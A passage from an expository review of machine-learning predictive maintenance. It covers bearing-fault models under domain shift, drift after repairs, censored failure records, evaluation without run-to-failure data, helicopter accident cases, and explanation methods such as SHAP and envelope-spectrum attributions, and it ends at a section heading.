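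Even on a familiar rig, it is hard to predict which new conditions will make a model less accurate. Zou and colleagues conclude that their model works well at speeds and loads inside the range of its training data and less well at the edges. Some of their results fit this. When they left out each of five loads in turn on the MFPT dataset, the model was 100 per cent accurate at four of them and 54 per cent accurate at the highest. However, on a dataset with ten shaft speeds, it was 88 per cent accurate at the lowest speed, 20 turns a second, and 57 per cent accurate at 40 turns a second, well inside the range. On XJTU-SY, it was least accurate at the middle one of three conditions. An engineer therefore can't assume that a model is reliable at a new speed just because it was trained at higher and lower ones.

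### From simulated and artificial faults to natural ones

Because real faults are scarce, many researchers train models on simulated or deliberate damage. *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure* (2025), a review of work on structures such as bridges, reports that models trained only on simulations tend to fail in the field because simulations leave out some of the damping, sensor noise and environmental variation, and the models fit the idealised physics too closely.

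In *FactoryNet*, Petersen, Jawahar and colleagues (2026) used two industrial robots to test models trained in simulation. One model could identify which stage of a pick-and-place task a robot was performing, with 67 to 76 per cent of the accuracy of a model trained on real data. But detectors trained on simulated faults found no signal of faults on either robot, and statistically aligning the simulated data with the real data did not help.

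The researchers then adjusted the simulator to reproduce the motor current during one real fault, an unexpected change in the weight the robot carried. The AUROC for that fault rose from 0.61 to between 0.91 and 0.98. But the adjustment required real examples of the fault, and the improvement did not carry over to the other robot. Even detectors trained on real faults did little better than chance on types of fault that were missing from their training data.

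Results on the Paderborn bearings are more encouraging. *Few-Shot Bearing Fault Diagnosis Based on Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2020) used artificial damage to train a network to adapt from a handful of examples, then gave it a few labelled recordings of natural damage. The network adapted to natural damage about as well as to new artificial damage, whereas an earlier transfer method had lost accuracy when moving from artificial to natural damage. However, the network still needed labelled recordings of natural damage. *Integrating Expert Knowledge with Domain Adaptation for Unsupervised Fault Diagnosis* (2021) argues that methods of this kind are of limited use if they depend on data from real faults, which a plant may not have.

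### What adaptation recovers and what data it needs

Domain generalisation needs no data from the new machine. It trains a model on several other sources in the hope that the patterns they share will also hold there. The gains can be very small. Zou and colleagues quote a benchmark on Paderborn data from new operating conditions, in which ordinary training averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy. The best of seven specialised methods reached 72.2 per cent and the worst 57.0 per cent. Their own model reached 82.8 per cent, though they also trained it on nine other datasets.

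Domain adaptation uses unlabelled recordings from the new machine and adjusts the model so that it represents them similarly to the training data. Raounak and colleagues point out that a machine without sensors has no recordings. A plant that already monitors its pumps will have plenty, but almost all will come from healthy pumps. If the training data come mostly from faulty machines, matching the two sets could make healthy pumps resemble damaged ones.

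Fine-tuning, which continues training on labelled examples from the new machine, gives the largest improvements. Zou and colleagues used five samples of each bearing condition, at no more than three combinations of speed and load. Accuracy rose from 20 to 96 per cent on XJTU-SY and from 41 to 82 per cent on Paderborn, but only from 28 to 57 per cent on the dataset with ten speeds.

These gains may be partly due to leakage, because the researchers drew the tuning samples from the target dataset and tested on the rest, apparently without separating the bearings. In any case, few plants could provide five labelled examples of every fault for a newly installed pump.

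### Drift after repairs and sensor replacement

A model can also become less accurate on the machine it was trained on. Martinez and colleagues list recalibrated sensors, replaced components and wear among the causes of this drift in wind turbines. After a recalibration, the model needs updating because its definition of normal is out of date. But the model is supposed to detect wear, so updating it to fit a worn machine would hide the problem. Martinez and colleagues therefore reject systems that retrain continuously on the latest data, because these can gradually learn to treat a failing component as normal.

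The alternative is to update the model only when a statistical test detects a change. Martinez and colleagues compared ten standard detectors with the periods of drift that four experts had marked in three years of data from 98 turbines. Precision, the share of alarms that matched a marked period, ranged from 26 to 57 per cent. The most precise detector found only 32 per cent of the marked periods. The experts had judged drift from graphs and had not yet checked their labels against maintenance records.

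The usual tests show that the data have changed but not whether the process, the instrument or the data connection is responsible (*Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, 2026). For example, a detector may report a failure when a line starts to process a new product, as Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues point out in *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (2026). Their method leaves the final decision to a human operator.

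A model can remain usable after a machine is repaired. In two of the three cases in *Fault Diagnosis using eXplainable AI* (2022), the researchers took the test bench apart to insert the faults, a step they compare to corrective maintenance. The model they had trained beforehand identified the faults without retraining.

Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2026), in *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model*, followed a model that predicted the drop in gas pressure across an air preheater at a working 660-megawatt coal plant in Pakistan. The model had an R² of 0.98 on test data from January. Between 7 and 10 April, its daily error was more than twice the January test error for three days in a row, which the team had defined as failure. They could not isolate the cause because they had also changed the interval between readings from ten minutes to eight.

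The researchers retrained the network on either 10 or 16 days of recent data. With 16 days, adjusting all its layers reduced the error to 0.0384, almost the same as the January figure of 0.0385. With 10 days, adjusting only the last layer worked best, with an error of 0.0400. The paper recommends an ensemble of networks for the shorter period, but the ensemble's error was higher, at 0.0564.

Recovery was quick because the plant measures the pressure drop anyway, so every prediction could soon be checked. But a bearing-fault detector's predictions can be checked only when someone opens a bearing. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a policy for deployed models that permits retraining only when labels (the correct answers) are available and show a loss of accuracy. Otherwise, the operator can raise an alert and keep watching, or go back to an earlier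 version of the model.

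## Failures that maintenance prevents and nobody observes

Checking a forecast of a part's remaining life requires knowing when the part failed, but maintenance crews try to prevent failures. Lillelund, Pannullo and colleagues (2024), in *RULSurv*, cite SKF figures showing that about 90 per cent of industrial bearings outlast the equipment around them and that crews replace only about 0.5 per cent because the bearing has failed. Shimizu, Perinpanayagam and Namoano (2023), in *Real-Time Prognostics and Health Management Without Run-to-Failure Data on Railway Assets*, say that successful practical uses of prognosis remain scarce because of the resulting lack of run-to-failure data.

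### A bearing replaced on day 10

Suppose a model predicts that a pump bearing will last another 30 days, and a fitter replaces it on day 10 during a planned stop. The maintenance team then knows only that the bearing lasted at least 10 days. It might have failed on day 11, day 30 or day 300, so the team can't tell whether the forecast was too long, about right or much too short.

The record can still show that a forecast was too short. If the model had predicted failure after five days, it would have been wrong by at least five, because the bearing was still running on day 10. But when a part is replaced early, the record can never show that a forecast was too long, which is the more dangerous error. A plant that replaces every part early could therefore collect years of records without any evidence that its model overestimates how long parts last.

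If a fitter replaces a bearing on the day of an alarm, the maintenance log will show an alarm, a new bearing and no failure, whether the alarm was correct or false.

### How survival analysis uses incomplete records

Statisticians call these incomplete records censored. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) distinguishes three types. In right censoring, the failure has not happened by the end of observation, as with the bearing replaced on day 10. In left censoring, it happened before observation began. In interval censoring, it happened at an unknown time between two known dates, such as those of monthly inspections.

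Survival analysis, a set of methods with roots in medicine and reliability engineering, can learn from both complete and censored records. Each record has a time t and an indicator δ, which is 1 if the part failed at t and 0 if observation stopped there while the part still worked. For right-censored data, the usual method chooses the model that maximises

L = product over all records of f(t)^δ × S(t)^(1−δ)

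where S(t) is the probability that a part lasts longer than t, and f(t) is the probability density of failure at t. A failure counts as evidence about when parts fail, and a censored record counts only as evidence that the part's life was longer than t.

Suppose ten bearings start work on the same day, and the plant replaces any survivors after 500 days. Four fail, at 100, 200, 300 and 400 days. Their average life of 250 days underestimates the life of bearings in general because it leaves out the six that lasted longest. If the failure rate is constant, the maximum-likelihood estimate of average life is the total running time divided by the number of failures, which is (1,000 + 6 × 500)/4, or 1,000 days. With that average, about 39 per cent of bearings should fail within 500 days, close to the four in ten that did.

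Lillelund and colleagues tested the benefit of using censored records on five XJTU-SY bearings that ran under the heaviest load. All five had complete records, so the researchers created censored ones by hiding the outcome for a random 25 per cent of the samples. A standard linear survival model had an average error of 14.7 minutes, and a more flexible random survival forest had an average error of 12.6 minutes. A linear model that could not use censored records had an average error of 18.5 minutes. The models differ in other ways, so the handling of censored data may not account for the whole gain. The researchers defined failure as the first clear change in a bearing's vibration, as detected by their own algorithm, rather than the end of the bearing's life.

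### When crews replace the parts that look worst

Hiding outcomes at random is a mild form of censoring. In a plant, crews usually replace a bearing early because something seems wrong with it, and the model's forecast may have prompted the replacement.

*On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (Lindqvist, 2007) explains why a maintenance log alone is not enough to work out how long parts would last without maintenance. Let F be the time at which a part would fail without maintenance, and M the time at which a crew would replace it. The log records only whichever comes first, and many different combinations of F and M would produce the same log. To make an estimate possible, analysts most often assume that F and M are independent. Lindqvist calls this assumption unreasonable for maintenance, because the crew is likely to know something about the part's condition and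 to use that knowledge to prevent a failure.

Dividing total running time by the number of observed failures can greatly overstate average life. Suppose 100 bearings would last 1,000 days on average, and the crew replaces 80 of them a few days before they would have failed. The other 20 fail in service. Total running time is about 100,000 days, and dividing it by 20 failures gives an average life of 5,000 days, five times the true figure. A planner who lengthened the inspection interval because of this estimate would be mistaking the success of the monitoring for evidence that the bearings need little monitoring.

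Under an alternative assumption, called random signs censoring, the crew's chance of catching a failing part does not depend on how long the part would have lasted. The 20 bearings that failed are then a fair sample of all 100, and their simple average, about 1,000 days, is the right estimate. But averaging only the failures was wrong for the ten bearings with a fixed replacement date. The right calculation depends on why the crew removed each part, so the log has to record the reason. Lindqvist also describes a "repair alert" model, which adds a function for how the crew's alertness changes over time.

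Acting on predictions can also make a good model score badly. Suppose a model catches 90 of 100 coming failures and the crew replaces all 90 parts in time. The log then contains ten failures without an alarm and 90 alarms without a failure. A careless analyst would conclude that the model detects nothing and that every alarm was false. Retraining on those labels would be worse, because the model would learn to treat the clearest signs of damage as harmless. Marking the 90 parts as censored instead of healthy avoids the false labels, but bias remains because the crew chose which parts to replace by their condition.

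### Scoring old forecasts against today's reading

For machines that never fail, Roychoudhury and colleagues treat the present sensor reading as a "pseudo ground truth", a stand-in for the missing failure, and ask how well earlier forecasts anticipated it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Each time the model runs, the plant stores its forecast of future sensor readings and its estimate of remaining life.
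2. On the day of the evaluation, an engineer takes today's reading and collects the forecasts from a chosen period before it.
3. A sensor forecast passes if the value it gave for today is within a set tolerance of the actual reading, such as 20 per cent.
4. For the remaining-life test, today's reading serves as if it were the failure threshold. A forecast passes if the time it gave for reaching this reading is within a set tolerance, such as 40 per cent, of the time the machine actually took. This is the alpha-lambda criterion with today in place of the failure.
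5. For each test, a weighted average of the passes gives a verdict for the day, "good" at 0.5 or above. A further weighted average of the daily verdicts gives a single indicator from 0 to 1.

The weights can be equal or favour recent results. The team applied the method to four systems in gas processing and power generation, each with about 200 to 340 days of data according to the paper's summary. The indicators below are averages over the last 30 per cent of each record and use sensor forecasts with equal weights. The verdicts are for a single moment in each record, with a tolerance of 20 per cent for sensor readings and 40 per cent for remaining life.

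| System | Sensor reading | Indicator from sensor forecasts | Verdict on sensor forecasts | Verdict on remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in a gas plant | Pressure drop | 0.950 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Insulating bushing in a power unit | Electrical conductance | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Hot-oil heater | Heat output | 0.763 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Gas-separation membrane | Carbon dioxide flow | 0.986 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

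All four indicators are rated "good", but all four predictions of remaining life are rated "bad", even with the tolerance doubled. For the heater, every earlier forecast also fell outside the limits, and the paper reports that the model consistently overestimated the remaining life. Each rating reflects a single point in time and may not be typical, but these are the results closest to what a maintenance planner needs.

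A model can pass one test and fail the other when a reading changes slowly, because a small error in the predicted level then becomes a large error in the predicted time. Suppose a filter's pressure drop is 2.0 psi today, and a forecast from 40 days ago put it at 1.8 psi. The error is 10 per cent, so the forecast passes the sensor-forecast test. But if the same forecast had the pressure drop reaching 2.0 psi only after 60 days, it fails the remaining-life test, which allows 24 to 56 days. A high indicator based on sensor forecasts is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict when to replace the filter.

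The heater's indicator also depends on the choice of weights, ranging from 0.600 to 0.800 across the paper's five weighting schemes. Roychoudhury and colleagues suggest tying supplier contracts to the indicator, which would give a supplier an incentive to choose the scheme with the highest result.

The method assumes that wear moves the reading in one direction, that the same process drives the wear throughout, and that the sensor is accurate. The first assumption may not hold for the membrane, because the flow of carbon dioxide depends on the feed rate as well as on the membrane's condition. If the flow drops when the feed rate is low and then recovers, it passes the same value several times, so there is no single correct date for the model to predict. A repair breaks the second assumption by resetting the wear, so the paper advises evaluating the periods before and after it separately.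 If the sensor slowly drifts, a model that has learned the drift can forecast the readings well even though both the forecasts and the readings misrepresent the machine's condition.

The most serious problem for bearings is that they deteriorate faster shortly before failure. Suppose vibration starts at 1.0 mm/s and grows by 0.02 mm/s a week, and the plant stops the machine at 4.0 mm/s. After 50 weeks the reading is 2.0 mm/s, and a model that extends the straight line has passed every check so far and predicts another 100 weeks. Then a piece of the raceway breaks away, and vibration doubles to the 4.0 mm/s limit in two days.

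Roychoudhury and colleagues acknowledge this case, and call good results at intermediate stages necessary but not sufficient for a reliable forecast. Even "necessary" may be too strong, since a model that forecasts slow early wear badly could still detect when a bearing is in its last two weeks of life. They also regard their four systems as empirical evidence that good intermediate forecasts indicate good forecasts of failure, but none of the four ran to failure, so the data cannot be used to test this claim. Researchers could test it with complete run-to-failure records, by computing the indicator on the early part of each record and checking whether the models that score best also predict the failure best.

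### Inspections, silent trials and controlled comparisons

A plant can recover some of the missing evidence by opening the parts it removes, since the fact that a part was rejected doesn't show how damaged it was. The June 2026 bulletin of the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) describes two tail rotor bearings that operators of AW139 helicopters had rejected during maintenance. Laboratory work showed fatigue damage on the races of one, which had 1,640 hours of use. The other, rejected after 628 hours because of excess grease, had minor wear on its cages but no damage to the races.

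Inspection can show that a part was damaged, but not when it would have failed. It also covers only the parts that someone removed, so to estimate how many faults a model misses, the plant would also have to open a sample of the parts the model classified as healthy. Often, even the removed parts are not examined. AW139 operators threw rejected bearings away because no rule required anyone to examine them. The AAIB had recommended in 2023 that manufacturers be required to examine critical parts removed from helicopters already in service, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rejected this, saying that existing rules were adequate.

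In a silent trial, the model runs on live data and the plant logs its predictions, but the crew doesn't see them and maintains the machines as before. The predictions therefore can't influence which parts the crew replaces, which removes the bias that comes from acting on them. Ordinary maintenance still prevents some failures, and these may be the easy ones that the model would also have caught. A silent trial can also be slow. If the plant's 40 oil pumps had only eight failures in two years and the model caught them all, its true rate of missed failures could still be as high as 31 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

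Withholding a model's alarms from maintenance staff is hard to justify when the predicted failure could kill someone. The plant could let an independent engineer see the most urgent alarms and order an inspection, but it would then not learn whether some of those parts would have failed. Engineers can also damage parts deliberately on a test rig. The CAA, the UK's aviation regulator, described a programme of this kind that began in 1991 with main gearboxes from S61 and Super Puma helicopters. Rig tests provide known faults without risk to passengers, though artificial faults may differ from natural ones.

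A controlled comparison tests the maintenance policy instead of each prediction. The company assigns some machines, ideally at random, to maintenance with the model and the rest to the existing schedule, then compares failures, repairs and downtime. It doesn't need to know when any replaced part would have failed, because the machines on the existing schedule show what happens without the model. The repair totals also include unnecessary repairs caused by false alarms. Again, there may be too few failures to draw a conclusion. Suppose a plant puts 20 pumps in each group, and after two years the group with the model has had no failures and the other has had four. If the model made no difference, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that all four failures occurred in the group without it. A company would probably need to combine results from many plants, or to measure something more common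 than failure, such as unplanned repairs.

### Reported successes in the US military

*Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the armed services had made limited progress with predictive maintenance in the 20 years since the Department of Defense first told them to adopt it, and did not regularly replace parts based on its forecasts. However, the Army said that predictive maintenance had helped it avoid four serious aircraft accidents, a category that covers deaths, destroyed aircraft and damage of at least $2 million. In one incident, sensors on an Apache helicopter detected a fault in a gearbox that might have failed within hours. The Navy and Marine Corps replaced contaminated or cracked bearings and other faulty parts on their H-1 helicopters, and estimated that this had avoided 29 emergency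 landings.

Finding a cracked bearing after an alarm is good evidence that the alarm was right. The number of emergency landings prevented is much less certain, because it depends on how many of the damaged parts would have failed in flight before a routine inspection found them. Army aviation officials told GAO that they could vouch for the benefits but lacked a specific metric and enough historical data to show cause and effect.

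Comparisons over time have a similar weakness. Incidents in which Navy pilots lacked oxygen or lost cabin pressure rose from 13 in 2010 to 165 in 2017, then fell by about 80 per cent after the Navy introduced a predictive tool in 2019. Any other fixes made in those years would also have contributed to the fall. The Marine Corps reported 32 per cent less downtime for its amphibious vehicles after 18 months of predictive maintenance, but without similar vehicles on the old schedule for comparison, it is hard to say how much of the reduction the predictions caused.

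The services have been slow to collect better evidence. By January 2026, seven of GAO's 16 recommendations were still open, and six of those concerned metrics for predictive maintenance or monitoring its results. The Navy has made the most progress, with a dashboard and annual reporting since 2025.

GAO also reports that sailors in the Navy's first shipboard demonstration did not act on the system's prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were incorrect. They acted on prompts more often in a second demonstration, after the Navy had corrected the algorithms and coached the crew. A silent trial might have exposed the errors before the sailors had reason to distrust the system.

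### Helicopter bearings that failed in service

Accident investigations have the opposite bias from lists of successes, because they start with failures that nobody prevented. They are still valuable because the outcome is known and investigators can check the sensor data for warning signs.

In December 2016, a Sikorsky S-92A lost control of its tail rotor while landing on a North Sea platform and turned about 180 degrees before stopping near the edge of the deck, with nobody hurt. AAIB's *Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* says that the vibration monitoring system had detected the failing bearing the day before. An engineer who reviewed the data overnight noticed an anomaly but missed the readings above the limit, partly because of how the software displayed them. The system recorded more high readings on the next day's first flight, but nobody was due to download them until the helicopter returned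 to Aberdeen.

The warning was also very short. According to AINonline's *UK S-92 Accident Investigators Recommend Real-time HUMS* (2018), only four flight hours passed between the first detectable damage and the failure. The operator downloaded data every five flight hours, although UK rules allowed intervals of up to 25. If failures occur at random times between downloads, a download will fall within a four-hour warning 80 per cent of the time with a five-hour interval, but only 16 per cent of the time with a 25-hour interval. A test of the detector alone does not measure this effect of the download interval.

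The AAIB recommended analysing vibration data almost immediately and telling pilots of any high reading at least before take-off and after landing. EASA decided in 2024 not to require this, arguing that a system reliable enough to tell a crew to land at once is very hard to build and that the instruction could itself be dangerous. The AAIB judged this reply inadequate because its recommendation had deliberately asked for warnings on the ground. EASA's argument is strong for an alarm over the sea, where a false one could lead to a needless ditching, but much weaker for one before take-off.

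The AW139 bearing failure that led to the 2026 bulletin could not have triggered an alarm, because the helicopter's monitoring system did not cover that bearing. The system had 17 vibration sensors and could cover 60 other components. In June 2022, mechanics at Norwich found a hole worn in the cover over the tail rotor bearing. The bearing had failed so badly that it fell apart as they removed it. In 2018, a similar bearing seized on an AW169 and caused a crash that killed all five people on board. A model can have an excellent record on the parts it monitors while the aircraft remains exposed to failures in other parts.

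Afterwards, AAIB investigators found a sign of the damage in data that the helicopter had recorded for other purposes. They used records from nearly 900 flights to track the average position of the pilot's pedals when the helicopter cruised at 145 to 150 knots. The position began to shift about 15 flight hours before the mechanics found the damage. One of the pilots had remarked during the last day's flying that the pedals seemed strange. The investigators found no similar shift in four helicopters with sound bearings, but they already knew which pattern to look for, and four helicopters are too few to estimate how often a pedal-position alarm would be false.

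## Explanations as a check on what a model has learned

A silent trial can take years to show that a model misses failures, but an explanation can show an engineer much sooner which signals the model responds to. For example, if a fault detector responds to the hum of a cooling fan, the plant can reject or repair it before someone changes the fan's settings and the alarms stop. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) points out that without an explanation, developers cannot easily see whether a model relies on spurious correlations, sensor faults or biases in the data.

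*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) defines the Clever Hans effect as correct prediction from the wrong features. The effect is named after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture.

An explanation could expose a shortcut that no split of the data would reveal, such as interference that appears in every faulty recording. This works only if the explanation correctly describes what the model computes and somebody recognises the signal as a shortcut. Explanations can be wrong, since different methods can produce different heat maps for the same model. Recognising a shortcut depends on how well engineers understand the machine.

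### Shapley values

Most explanations in this field are feature attributions, which assign each input a score for its contribution to a model's output. The best-known method, SHAP, calculates these scores with a formula from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members.

Suppose a model estimates the probability of a bearing fault from a pump's vibration and temperature. Its average output is 10 per cent, but for one pump, with high readings from both sensors, it is 70 per cent. To divide the difference between the sensors, SHAP needs to know what the model would output if it had only one of the readings. It keeps that reading, replaces the other with values drawn from the data, and averages the results:

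| Readings known | Average output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Vibration only | 40% |
| Temperature only | 20% |
| Both | 70% |

Adding the vibration reading first raises the output from 10 to 40 per cent, or 30 points. Adding it second raises the output from 20 to 70 per cent, or 50 points. The Shapley value for vibration is the average of these two increases, 40 points. Temperature adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its value is 20 points. The two values add up to 60 points, the full difference between the output for this pump and the average output. The order matters because high vibration raises this model's output more when the bearing is also hot, and the Shapley value splits that joint effect equally between the two readings.

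The general formula, as given by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CS-SHAP*, is

φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where φᵢ is the value for feature i, n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of the other features. The number of features in S is s, and v(S) is the average output when the model has only those features. With two sensors, both weights are one half. Each extra feature doubles the number of sets, so for a vibration signal with thousands of measurements, software has to estimate the values from a sample of sets.

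A Shapley value describes how a feature affected the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (2026), a study of dairy-processing equipment, makes this point about one of its test records. A negative value means that the feature moved the prediction towards "normal", compared with the model's average output, not that it made the model less accurate. To find out whether a feature reduces accuracy, a developer has to remove it and test again, which is called an ablation experiment. If the model relied on a fan's hum, SHAP would assign importance to the hum just as it would to the impacts from a pit.

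### LIME, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM

LIME makes many small changes to one input, records the model's outputs and fits a weighted sum to them. For the pump, the sum might add 8 percentage points to the estimated probability for each extra 1 mm/s of vibration and 1 percentage point for each extra degree. These weights are the explanation, and they apply only to inputs close to the original.

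Integrated Gradients starts from a neutral input b, such as a signal of all zeros, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. The attribution for feature i is

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × the average slope of the output with respect to feature i along the line

and the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for x and b.

Grad-CAM works with convolutional networks, which slide small filters along a signal or across an image. It weights each filter's response in a late layer by how strongly that filter affects the output, then combines the responses into a coarse heat map.

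One way to check such explanations is to hide the parts of the input that they rate as important. *Explainable AI guided unsupervised fault diagnostics for high-voltage circuit breakers* (2025) did this with Integrated Gradients and found that hiding the highly rated parts changed the classifier's confidence more than hiding random parts did. This is evidence that the explanation describes the classifier, but the result would be the same if the classifier relied on a shortcut.

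*Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing* (Ahangar, Farhat and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these methods to models that inspect castings and metal surfaces and monitor machines by sound. It reports that the explanations matched physical defects and faults, but it did not measure the agreement or test whether the explanations helped operators. An inspector can see whether a heat map covers a hole in a casting. A heat map of 16,000 vibration measurements is much harder to judge, and, as *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) points out, there is no theoretical value to compare it with.

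### Moving attributions to the envelope spectrum

*Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* (Decker, Lebacher and Tresp, 2023) compares a model's attributions with what an engineer would expect for outer-ring faults. It moves the attributions from the raw signal to the envelope spectrum, where an engineer can calculate in advance which frequencies should matter.

The method splits a vibration signal x into two parts:

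z = F(|x + iH(x)|)

r = the angle of x + iH(x)

Here i is the square root of −1, F is the Fourier transform, which converts a signal to frequencies, and H is the Hilbert transform, which shifts each frequency by a quarter of a cycle. The first part, z, is the envelope spectrum. The second, r, is the phase, which records where the vibration is in its cycle at each moment. Together they contain the whole signal, which the formula

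x = F⁻¹(z) × cos(r)

recovers exactly. Decker and colleagues attach this formula to the front of a trained network as an extra layer and hold r fixed. The network gives the same outputs as before, but its input is now the envelope spectrum, so SHAP or any similar method can assign credit to each frequency in it. The network needs no retraining.

They then calculate how much of the credit falls where an engineer would look:

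share = sum of |φᵢ| at the expected fault frequencies ÷ sum of |φᵢ| at all frequencies

If the attributions for a signal have a total size of 10, and 3 of that is at the expected frequencies, the share is 0.3. The expected frequencies are the outer-ring frequency and ten harmonics (multiples of it), each with a margin of 2 per cent because the frequencies of real bearings can differ that much from the calculated values. At 1,500 revolutions per minute, the resulting bands cover less than 1 per cent of the spectrum, so a share of 0.1 would be more than ten times what evenly spread attributions would give. A second measure, a signal-to-noise ratio, compares the squared attributions inside the bands with those outside.

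Because r stays fixed, the method assigns no importance to anything the network learns from the phase, including the frequency of the ringing. A steady hum has a flat envelope, so the method could miss a network's reliance on such a hum.

### Three networks trained on artificial damage

Decker and colleagues cut Paderborn recordings into quarter-second signals and trained three networks to tell healthy bearings from bearings with outer-ring damage. They used a convolutional network, a fully connected network, and an LSTM, which reads a signal in order and retains information from earlier steps. All the training faults were artificial, and the bearings ran at 1,500 revolutions per minute. They tested the networks first on natural damage from five other bearings, then on natural damage at 900 revolutions per minute, a speed absent from the training data.

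For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple rule that reports a fault when enough of the envelope spectrum's energy is at the expected frequencies. They chose its threshold separately for each dataset to maximise F1, a score that combines precision with recall (the true positive rate).

| Model | Training: precision | Training: recall | Natural faults: precision | Natural faults: recall | New speed: precision | New speed: recall |
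|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.992 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.956 | 0.994 | 0.581 |
| LSTM | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.814 | 0.996 | 0.524 |
| Fully connected | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.958 | 0.639 | 0.487 | 0.462 |
| Envelope rule | 0.949 | 0.815 | 0.701 | 0.751 | 0.657 | 0.844 |

All three networks detected more than 99 per cent of the training faults, but their recall on natural faults ranged from 0.639 to 0.956.

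To test whether they could have predicted this from explanations, the researchers took 200 training signals that each network had classified as faulty. They computed attributions with Shapley values, LIME, Integrated Gradients and GradSHAP, a gradient-based variant of SHAP. Among faults that the envelope rule could also detect, the convolutional network's attributions agreed most with engineering knowledge, followed by those of the LSTM and then the fully connected network. The networks' recall on natural faults followed the same order. In one example of natural damage, the convolutional network detected the fault mainly from the peak at the outer-ring frequency. The fully connected network missed it and gave most weight to several unrelated peaks.

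At the new speed, agreement was low for all three networks but clearly higher for the convolutional network and the LSTM, which still raised very few false alarms. Only 48.7 per cent of the fully connected network's alarms were correct, which is hardly better than random because 45 per cent of the signals were faulty. A plant could make the same comparison on a new pump without any confirmed faults, using only the signals that the network classifies as faulty, the shaft speed and the bearing's dimensions.

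### Is the ranking good evidence?

Three networks can be ranked in six ways, so a measure unrelated to performance would match their ranking by recall one time in six. The result at 900 revolutions per minute adds little evidence, because it comes from the same three networks and separates only the worst from the other two.

The training scores would also have put the networks in the right order. The F1 scores implied by the table are 0.995 for the convolutional network, 0.994 for the LSTM and 0.988 for the fully connected network. Few engineers would choose a model based on such small differences, and recall alone would have put the fully connected network ahead of the LSTM. Still, the experiment cannot show that the explanations added information the scores lacked.

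The networks had also trained on the healthy bearings used in the tests. Paderborn University's *Operating Conditions* lists three settings at 1,500 revolutions per minute and one at 900, each with 20 four-second recordings. If the signals do not overlap, one bearing can supply at most 960 quarter-second signals at the higher speed and 320 at the lower. The networks trained on about 5,260 healthy signals, and the new-speed test contained about 1,690. Supplying either number would take all six healthy bearings in the dataset, so the training and test data must have shared them.

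The precision figures are therefore weak evidence of how often the network would raise a false alarm on a new healthy bearing. This problem affects recall less, because the bearings with natural damage were new to the network. But a network that had learned to recognise the six healthy bearings and called everything else faulty would score well on both measures. Vieira and colleagues' network, which also received raw Paderborn signals, did barely better than chance when the healthy test bearings were new as well. The convolutional network's attention to the outer-ring frequency is some evidence that it learned more than how to recognise the six bearings, but not that it would do well on a new healthy bearing.

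Agreement with engineering knowledge also does not show whether a model is good enough to use. The convolutional network had the best agreement but still missed 42 per cent of natural faults at the new speed. The envelope rule missed 16 per cent, but it raised many more false alarms and used a threshold tuned on the test data. The network might also have missed fewer faults with a lower alarm threshold, since almost all its alarms were correct.

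The check is weakest on faults that the envelope rule misses, which is where a network would be most useful. The rule missed about 18 per cent of the training faults. The networks detected nearly all of the faults it missed, but every network's agreement with engineering knowledge was low on them. The networks may have found real signs of damage that envelope analysis misses, or they may have used a shortcut, and an engineer cannot tell which from the calculated fault frequencies.

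### Tests with known causes

Researchers can test an explanation method more directly on simulated faults, because they know which parts of the signal separate the classes. Chen and colleagues simulated a healthy machine and two faults. Every signal contained the same series of impacts, at 50 per second. Each also contained another series, at 100 per second for one fault, 125 for the other, and a random rate for the healthy machine. A convolutional network separated the classes with 99.98 per cent accuracy.

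SHAP on the envelope spectrum correctly gave the shared impacts no credit and counted each fault's own impacts towards that fault and against the other classes. Grad-CAM and ordinary SHAP on the raw signal did poorly because the impacts came at a different moment in each signal. These results support the central step of Decker and colleagues' method. They do not replicate the comparison of networks, because Chen and colleagues did not test whether agreement with engineering knowledge predicts performance on new bearings.

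Chen and colleagues' own method assigns credit to pairs of frequencies, each combining the rate at which impacts occur with a frequency at which the machine rings. On CWRU data, an outer-race fault caused ringing near 2,870 and 3,400 Hz, both at about 108 impacts a second. Envelope attributions showed that the impact rate mattered, but not which ringing the network relied on. The paired method showed that the network relied more on the ringing at 3,400 Hz. Attributions on the ordinary spectrum gave both positive and negative credit for the same prediction to the frequency near 3,300 Hz, where an inner-race fault and a ball fault both caused ringing.

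According to the paired method, the network classified a healthy CWRU bearing as healthy largely because of a steady tone at 360 Hz, 12 times the shaft's rate of rotation. Envelope attributions showed no important frequency, as expected for a steady tone. Bearing theory gives no obvious reason to treat this tone as a sign of health, and the CWRU data contain only two healthy bearings, so the tone may come from the rig or from one bearing. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a possible shortcut. They checked the explanations against characteristics of each class that they had first identified from the same data, and the tone was one of them. Such a check cannot detect a shortcut that is already part of its reference.

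### Explanations in terms of concepts

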